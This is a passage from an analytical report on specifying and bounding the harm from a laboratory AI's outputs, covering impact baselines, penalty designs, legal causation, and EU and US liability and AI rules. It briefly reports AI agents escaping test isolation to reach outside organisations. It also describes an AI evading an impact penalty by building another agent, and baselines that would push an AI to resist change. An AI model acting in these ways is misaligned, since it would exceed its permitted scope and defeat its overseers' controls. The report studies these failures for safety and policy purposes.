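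In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use a default action instead of a default utility. For a doctor, the default might be to follow clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows them could then never harm a patient, even one who has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If the laboratory's default were to meet the industry's dust limit, illness among workers at that limit would not count as harm. A regulator might accept this definition because a company can know in advance whether it complies, but it is a poor definition for a guarantee about the workers' health.

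The result also depends on which alternatives the model includes. If the enzyme replaces a more dangerous chemical, a dusty powder may leave workers better off than no enzyme, but worse off than the same enzyme in granules. Beckers and colleagues make this point with the example of a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash. The driver insists that an alert would have been better still.

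The size of the model is a further obstacle. Deciding whether an action caused harm is computationally intractable in general, but Beckers and colleagues expect models to have few enough variables for a computer to check every case. A model that connects drums, factories, farms and markets may have too many variables for that.

### Different ways of doing nothing

"If the AI had done nothing" can refer to more than one course of events. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three baselines and the trouble each causes when an AI tries to keep the world close to it:

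| Baseline | What it compares the world with | What can go wrong in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The world when the AI was first switched on | The AI has a reason to resist every change, such as a rise in sugar prices after a drought |
| Initial inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | The AI has a reason to undo its past effects, for instance by cutting off a customer who now depends on the enzyme |
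| Future inaction | The world if the AI stopped acting now | Stopping may be dangerous, for instance if a reactor needs constant cooling |

Future inaction seems the most natural choice for a decision about the next drum, because it isolates what that drum adds. To capture delayed effects, the model has to be run forward twice, once with the drum and once without it, with the AI doing nothing more in either run. For a disease that takes ten years to appear, each run must cover at least ten years.

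Dalrymple's 2022 plan used two baselines. It suggested that everyone should have enough resources for at least their previous standard of living, which compares outcomes with the initial state. But while the AI was building its first planetary infrastructure, only the difference made by its own actions would count.

### The time horizon

A guarantee gets weaker the more steps it has to cover. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, an error rate of at most 0.001 per step leaves about 99% confidence after 10 steps and about 37% after 1,000.

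For the enzyme, the bound depends on the length of a step. Ten years is 10 steps if each step is a year, but about 3,650 if each step is a day, and the bound then falls to about 2.6%. To keep it at 99%, the daily chance of error would have to be below about one in 360,000. Treating a year as one step does not make the problem easier, because the modellers then need evidence that the model has a 99.9% chance of being right about a whole year. The bound is pessimistic, though, since a model can be wrong about one day's deliveries without anybody falling ill.

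Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short deployments with a fresh verification after each, which would work better for commands to a valve than for drums already sold. The laboratory could design an enzyme that loses its activity within six months, or license its design files for a year at a time. But an inactive protein may still cause allergies, and an expired licence does not delete existing copies of the files.

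A deadline can also hide harm. The verdict on corn ethanol depended on whether one counted emissions over 30 years or 200. A ten-year specification would give the laboratory's AI no reason to avoid a disease that appears in the eleventh year. But a deadline can also restrain an AI's ambitions. Dalrymple's 2022 plan would have limited the top-level AI's planning to some number of decades, so it would have no reason to make arrangements permanent.

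### When to stop tracing consequences

Even within ten years, an output has too many consequences to trace. A lorry full of enzyme delays other drivers, some of whom miss trains and meet people they would not otherwise have met. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast should not count as a large impact, because all sorts of small events could have decided such an election. They look for changes that someone could predict.

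Counting only predictable effects is sensible for lorries and breakfasts, but it makes the specification weaker where people know less. In 1930 nobody could have predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, so the damage would not have counted. A rule that ignored effects below a certain size would also have failed, since each can of aerosol contributed very little. Clearance limits for radioactive material deal with small effects better, because they allow for one person being exposed to several sources.

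### Penalising every effect except the intended one

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid listing harms at all. They would give an AI a goal and penalise it for changing anything else much. Its overall score would be

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the goal, R measures impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The score for the goal has an upper limit, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact with an enormous success. The penalty has no limit.

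The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite meaning, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the signal to start the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing figures on the Shanghai stock exchange. If v stands for a complete set of values, one possible penalty is

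R = maxᵥ |P(v if the AI is on) − P(v if it is off)|.

The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these measurements. The AI would also run in a sealed box, meant to hide from people whether it was on rather than to confine it, so that only its decisions, and not its mere existence, could affect the world.

However, a useful output is meant to change the world. If the laboratory's enzyme lets people wash clothes in cold water, electricity use falls and the AI is penalised for succeeding. Armstrong and Levinstein propose special arrangements and loopholes to exempt the desired effect, since people often have a clearer idea of the good they want than of all the harm they fear. But using less electricity for washing also reduces the fuel that power stations need, which affects fuel prices and jobs. The designers have to decide which of these effects to exempt,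 and that requires a model of the enzyme's consequences.

They could choose a different baseline, in which people receive the same enzyme from another source. The penalty would then cover only the AI's side effects, such as taking over a power station to run its reactors. But the baseline would contain the same dust and sick workers, so the penalty would not count the harm that the outcome specification was supposed to prevent.

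Later methods measure impact by what the AI could still achieve. One of them, attainable utility, gives the AI a set of extra goals and penalises any action that makes them much easier or harder to reach. Suppose that two such goals have values of 10 and 5 if the AI does nothing, and 12 and 4 after some action. The penalty is

(|12 − 10| + |4 − 5|) / (10 + 5) = 0.2.

Relative reachability instead penalises an action only if it makes some possible state of the world harder for the AI to reach. This covers irreversible actions such as breaking a vase, even when nobody has listed vases as something to protect.

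Both methods measure the AI's own abilities, which might change little if a worker lost the use of a lung. Naiff and Goel also describe how an AI penalised for gaining power can avoid the penalty by building another agent, whose power does not count. An output could serve the same purpose, for instance if the laboratory's AI wrote the control software for a customer's factory.

Djaffal and colleagues point to newer work that measures people's power to influence what happens to them, including a 2026 proposal by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. Such a measure could register the damaged lung, provided the world model included the worker.

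Any measure of impact requires judgements about what matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an earlier thought experiment in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact meant the amount of mass displaced, killing everybody would be trivial compared with shifting those orbits.

### Would such a model make the bounded domain unnecessary?

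Anyone who could model lungs, factories, farms and markets this well could presumably also verify an AI that acted on them directly. Engineers confined the AI to the laboratory because doing so did not require such a model.

The objection holds for a specification as broad as "no harm to anybody". It is weaker for narrower ones, because a boundary makes the model much simpler. An AI with an internet connection can send emails, trade shares and hire people, and h would have to describe the world's response to all of these. As long as nothing escapes, the laboratory's AI can affect the outside world only through drums, files, findings and prices. If the company sells only drums, h has even less to cover.

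The model can also be coarse if it errs on the side of caution. Suppose toxicologists are confident that a worker who inhales less than 10 micrograms of the enzyme a day stays healthy, and that nobody can open more than 20 drums a day. (Both figures are invented.) Then a drum that releases less than

10 / 20 = 0.5 micrograms

of dust is safe, even if the worker inhales every particle. This calculation needs no model of the room, the ventilation or the worker's habits, and it turns the outcome specification into a limit that the dispatch desk can test. The price is that the desk will reject many drums that would be harmless in a well-ventilated factory.

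The method works because this disease always depends on the amount of dust inhaled, and the drum limits that amount. Limiting a single quantity would not control the effects of a design file, which recipients can copy and change, or of a price that other companies respond to with their own prices.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a broader reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI reliably carries out a complicated plan. They argue that if the world is predictable enough for such a plan to work, it should be predictable enough for an adequate world model. This is a good answer for deliberate plans, but accidents can happen whether or not anyone can predict them, as when CFCs destroyed ozone for decades without anybody planning it.

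A cautious rule can sometimes prevent harm that nobody foresaw. A rule against releasing large amounts of any gas that lasts for decades in the air could have stopped CFCs even if nobody knew what chlorine does to ozone. It would also have blocked harmless long-lived gases, and without CFCs people might have kept using refrigerators that leaked ammonia and sulphur dioxide into their kitchens.

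## Who answers for an output after it has left

A company that cannot model how its enzyme affects people's lungs might leave that problem to others. The factory that buys the enzyme chooses the ventilation and masks, labour inspectors can visit, and a court can award damages to a worker who falls ill. If others take responsibility for the enzyme once it leaves the laboratory, the laboratory's guarantee may rightly end there. Much of industry works this way. A steelmaker, for example, certifies the strength of its beams and leaves the design of the bridge to an engineer, who knows the span and the traffic.

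### Later choices

The philosophical case comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Michael Moore sets out their account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same name. They hold that a cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm. Of the countless necessary conditions, only free, informed human acts and freak coincidences count as causes, and the rest are background. If another such act or coincidence comes between the first one and the harm, the first becomes background too.

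Moore gives the example of a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger then relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the usual doctrine, the man who planted the bomb did not legally cause the guard's death.

Honoré defended the idea in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. If everyone whose help was necessary shared equally in the result, a student's success in an exam would belong as much to the parents, teacher and doctor as to the student. People can regard their successes and failures as their own only if responsibility for them does not spread indefinitely.

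In English and American courts, a later person's act breaks the chain of causation only if that person acts voluntarily, without coercion and for reasons the first person did not supply. The later person must also be a responsible agent, and must usually intend the harm or be reckless about it, not merely careless. So a customer who grinds up the enzyme and sprays it at a rival breaks the chain, but a worker who opens a drum clumsily does not. A customer whom the laboratory never told about the dust doesn't break it either, because that customer's choice was not informed. Nor does software that automatically reorders the enzyme when the price falls, because it makes no free choice.

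The main limit on the argument is that the first person is often still responsible for foreseeable misuse. In one of Honoré's examples, somebody wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by, even if blocking the path also made that more likely. Some legal theorists would ask whether the harm was of the type that made the original act risky. Honoré points out that the answer depends on how one describes the risk, since falling into a canal may or may not be the same risk as being thrown in.

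Responsibility is easier to assign in other cases. If a company sells a pathogen's DNA to anyone who orders it, the sale is wrong mainly because a buyer might misuse the DNA, so that misuse can hardly excuse the seller. The same reasoning applies to a design file that the laboratory knows people could adapt to make a poison. This gives companies a reason not to study what customers might do, since studying it makes more misuse foreseeable. Courts reduce that incentive by asking what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

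Critics of Hart and Honoré find their criteria too vague to settle disputed cases, and some would ask directly who should bear the risk. Many economists answer that it should be whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the laboratory could enclose its enzyme in granules for £50,000 a year, while each of its 1,000 customers would have to spend £500 a year on ventilation. On this view, the laboratory should bear the risk regardless of who made the last free choice, because prevention there would cost a tenth as much.

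Hart and Honoré's account is also about who is responsible, whereas a guarantee is about what will happen. A poisoned worker is equally ill whether the cause was a malicious colleague or a defective drum. The account may show that the company should not have to answer for some misuse, but it cannot show that the misuse will not happen.

### Contained use and deliberate release

European rules on genetically modified organisms separate what happens inside a facility from what happens after something leaves it. They were not written for AI, so they apply here only by analogy.

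Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms. A laboratory assigns its work to one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, and applies the matching containment measures. Work in the two riskier classes cannot start without the authorities' consent. There must be an emergency plan if a failure of containment could cause serious danger. The directive defines an accident as a significant and unintended release, which corresponds to an output's escape from a bounded domain.

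Deliberate release comes under a different law, Directive 2001/18/EC, which covers both field trials and sales. Consent to keep an organism in a sealed vessel does not include consent to release it. The applicant has to assess four kinds of effect on health and the environment:

| Effect | Meaning in the directive | Possible equivalent for the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Comes from the organism itself, without a chain of events | Dust irritates a worker's lungs |
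| Indirect | Comes through a chain of events, including changes in use or management | Customers stop using masks because the label calls the enzyme mild |
| Immediate | Appears during the release | A worker has an allergic reaction on the first day |
| Delayed | Appears later, or after the release has ended | Lung disease develops after ten years |

Indirect effects include some that depend on people's free choices. If farmers spray more weedkiller because a modified crop can survive it, the assessment should include the extra spraying, even though each farmer chose to spray. Under Hart and Honoré's account, the farmers might be responsible for any resulting damage, but the directive requires the applicant to consider it in advance, whoever would be to blame.

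Permission to sell lasts for at most ten years at a time, and the company must watch for harmful effects, including ones its assessment did not predict. Under the directive's step-by-step principle, companies reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if earlier results justify it. Passing a modified microbe to another laboratory for contained use does not count as placing it on the market. The legal boundary is therefore the end of containment, and the microbe may have changed owners several times by then.

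An AI rule built this way would require one permission to run the AI inside the laboratory and another to release an enzyme. The company could offer its proof about the vessels as evidence for the laboratory permission. The release permission would require a separate assessment of all four kinds of effect, including those that depend on how customers are likely to behave. The company might start by supplying a few factories and check their workers' health before selling more widely. The release permission would expire, and the company would have to report harms that nobody had predicted.

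Such a rule would suit drums better than the laboratory's other outputs. A regulator could not assess a new price every five minutes, so it would have to approve the method of setting prices. Expiry would also do little about a design file that people had already copied.

The present directives would not cover the laboratory's purified enzyme either. They apply to organisms, meaning things that can replicate or transfer genetic material, which excludes a protein without living cells or a sequence in a computer file. Other laws, such as those on chemicals, may cover the enzyme, but somebody has to check that each output comes under one of them. Requiring separate permission can also be very restrictive. By 2025, farmers in the European Union were growing only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, though political opposition was part of the reason.

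### Paying for defective products

Product liability applies after harm has occurred. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

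The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It also counts digital manufacturing files, which contain the instructions for a machine to make a physical object, so the laboratory's design file might be a product if a licensee's equipment can run it directly. The directive excludes information, so a published finding or a recipe that people have to read and interpret probably would not be a product.

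The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a tired worker's mistake. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Someone else's later choice therefore protects a manufacturer much less under these rules than Hart and Honoré's account might suggest.

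A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the literature. Member states may exclude this defence. Where they allow it, it is strongest for an enzyme unlike any known before, and a worker injured by such an enzyme may receive no compensation.

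The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, but it can last 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The longer period would cover many cases of the lung disease in the example. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so a competitor ruined by the laboratory's low price would have no claim under it.

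The enzyme may also be a component of somebody else's detergent. Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable if the component makes the finished product defective. The component's maker is not liable if the fault lies in the finished product's design or in instructions from that product's manufacturer.

The American rule is similar. Section 5 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that courts may choose to follow, makes a component seller liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm. The seller is also liable if it takes a substantial part in fitting the component into the product's design, and the combination makes the product defective and causes the harm. A laboratory that sells a standard enzyme would usually not be liable for a customer's badly designed detergent, but it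 might be if its AI helped develop the detergent.

The rule exists because the maker of the finished product is better placed to judge the design. But the company that is clearly responsible may be unable to pay, as happened with jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek. Vitek made the implants with Teflon from the chemical manufacturer DuPont, and many of them broke up inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because the Teflon itself was not defective and DuPont had not designed the implants.

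The same weakness reduces the incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose that the laboratory's company is worth £50 million and its enzyme has a 1% chance of causing £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £10 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is 1% of £50 million, or £500,000. A £2 million safety measure that eliminated the risk would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though it would save society far more than it cost. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could estimate the risk, which is hard for a product without a safety record.

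### Rules written for AI

Under Article 2, the European Union's AI Act applies to companies outside the Union if the output of their AI system is used inside it. A company could not avoid the rules by running a recruitment system in another country and sending only the system's recommendations to a European employer.

In the Act, "output" includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. An enzyme design sent to a factory in Germany might qualify. A drum of enzyme made in Brazil under an AI's control probably would not, because the AI's output was the command to the valve. Even where the Act applies, the main duties depend on the kind of system and its purpose, so using an output in Europe does not mean anyone has to assess all its later effects.

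The Act exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", that are made and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that used an AI only to discover enzymes and publish them might therefore fall outside the Act, even though its findings would be available to everyone.

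The exemption for testing became controversial after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations during tests. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach. The exemption is hard to apply when a company plans to test an agent only in isolation but the agent acts in the real world. Because the agents escaped, these incidents do not settle how the Act treats outputs that a company releases on purpose.

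European politicians disagree about whether current law is enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, has repeatedly said that the Act can deal with the risks from autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament see gaps. The Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims easier to prove. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026.

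American legislators have proposed making developers more directly responsible. In November 2026, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the developers of the most advanced models. States could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. As of 4 December, the draft had one Republican backer and was not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

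That liability would fit an agent that breaks into another company's computers. It fits a drum of enzyme less well, since the company intended to sell the drum, and the harm comes from the product rather than from anything the model did to the worker. A separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Some senators from both parties want both the makers and the users of advanced models to be liable when somebody misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The maker would then remain responsible alongside a user who later chose to misuse the model.

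### When nobody takes over

Relying on other institutions works only if there is one for each output and it can act in time. For the example laboratory, selling in the European Union, the position is roughly this:

| Output | Does anyone have to approve it first? | Who might have to pay for harm? | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drum of enzyme | Sometimes, depending on its use | The laboratory, if the enzyme is defective | Yes, if the customer has not used it |
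| Design file | Usually not | The laboratory in some cases, or the licensee | Not once people have copied it |
| Published finding | Usually not | Often nobody | No |
| Price | No | The laboratory, if it breaks competition law | It can change the price, but a bankrupt rival may not return |

AI can outpace regulation even when its output is a drum of enzyme. The Claude agents that found the unfamiliar enzyme system searched for 21 hours, whereas the new product liability rules took more than four years to go from proposal to application. A slow regulator is much less dangerous when enzymes need its approval before they leave the laboratory. A laboratory that designs 50 enzymes a year, with a regulator that can assess ten, would have 200 waiting after five years. If the law requires approval first, those 200 stay in the laboratory, and the delay hurts the company and its customers. If the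 company may sell until the regulator objects, they are already in use, and workers bear the risk.

Findings are harder to control. The directives on modified organisms do not cover a published genetic sequence, the product liability directive excludes information, and the AI Act exempts some research and its output. A government can still restrict some dangerous information, and companies can consult officials first, as they did about the recent weaknesses in cryptography, but nobody can withdraw a finding after publishing it. There are good reasons not to require a licence for every finding. Most are useful, and publishing them freely lets other scientists catch mistakes.

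Often no single party causes a market effect. When the laboratory's purchases raise the price of sugar, thousands of farmers each decide whether to clear a little more land. Blaming only the farmers ignores the demand that made clearing profitable, but the laboratory is only one source of that demand. Competition law has a similar gap because it mainly prohibits agreements between companies, and two pricing agents may keep prices high without making one. A lawsuit against one company would rarely be enough. Governments can respond with taxes, quotas or limits on the whole market, but they need to notice the effect first.

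These gaps are a reason to strengthen society's defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models and restricting access to them. They also think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, which would give institutions some time to adapt.

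Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but a new drug still needs clinical trials that take years, so they ask how trials could become faster while still serving their purpose. The equivalent for the enzyme would be a quicker and more reliable test for lung damage, available to every manufacturer. It would reduce the regulator's backlog and work equally well on enzymes from an AI with no guarantee.

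This is a strong argument for not relying on the laboratory alone, but a weaker one for leaving the laboratory's specification at the boundary, because defences take time to build and somebody has to pay for them. If hospitals treat the sick workers and the public pays for the monitoring, the company keeps the profit from the enzyme while others bear part of its cost, which economists call an externality. Ammann raises this concern in ARIA's 2026 thesis, asking how people can share the benefits of AI-enabled research and have its downsides "actively mitigated rather than left as externalities". The thesis lists this as an open problem, along with how to keep the institutions that use the technology accountable and open to challenge.

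Regulators may themselves need AI to keep up. With it, a regulator might assess all 50 enzymes a year, but its decisions would depend on another system's model of the outside world, which might also leave out the cleaner who empties the dust filters. The cleaner would still need an official who could explain the approval and had the power to withdraw it.
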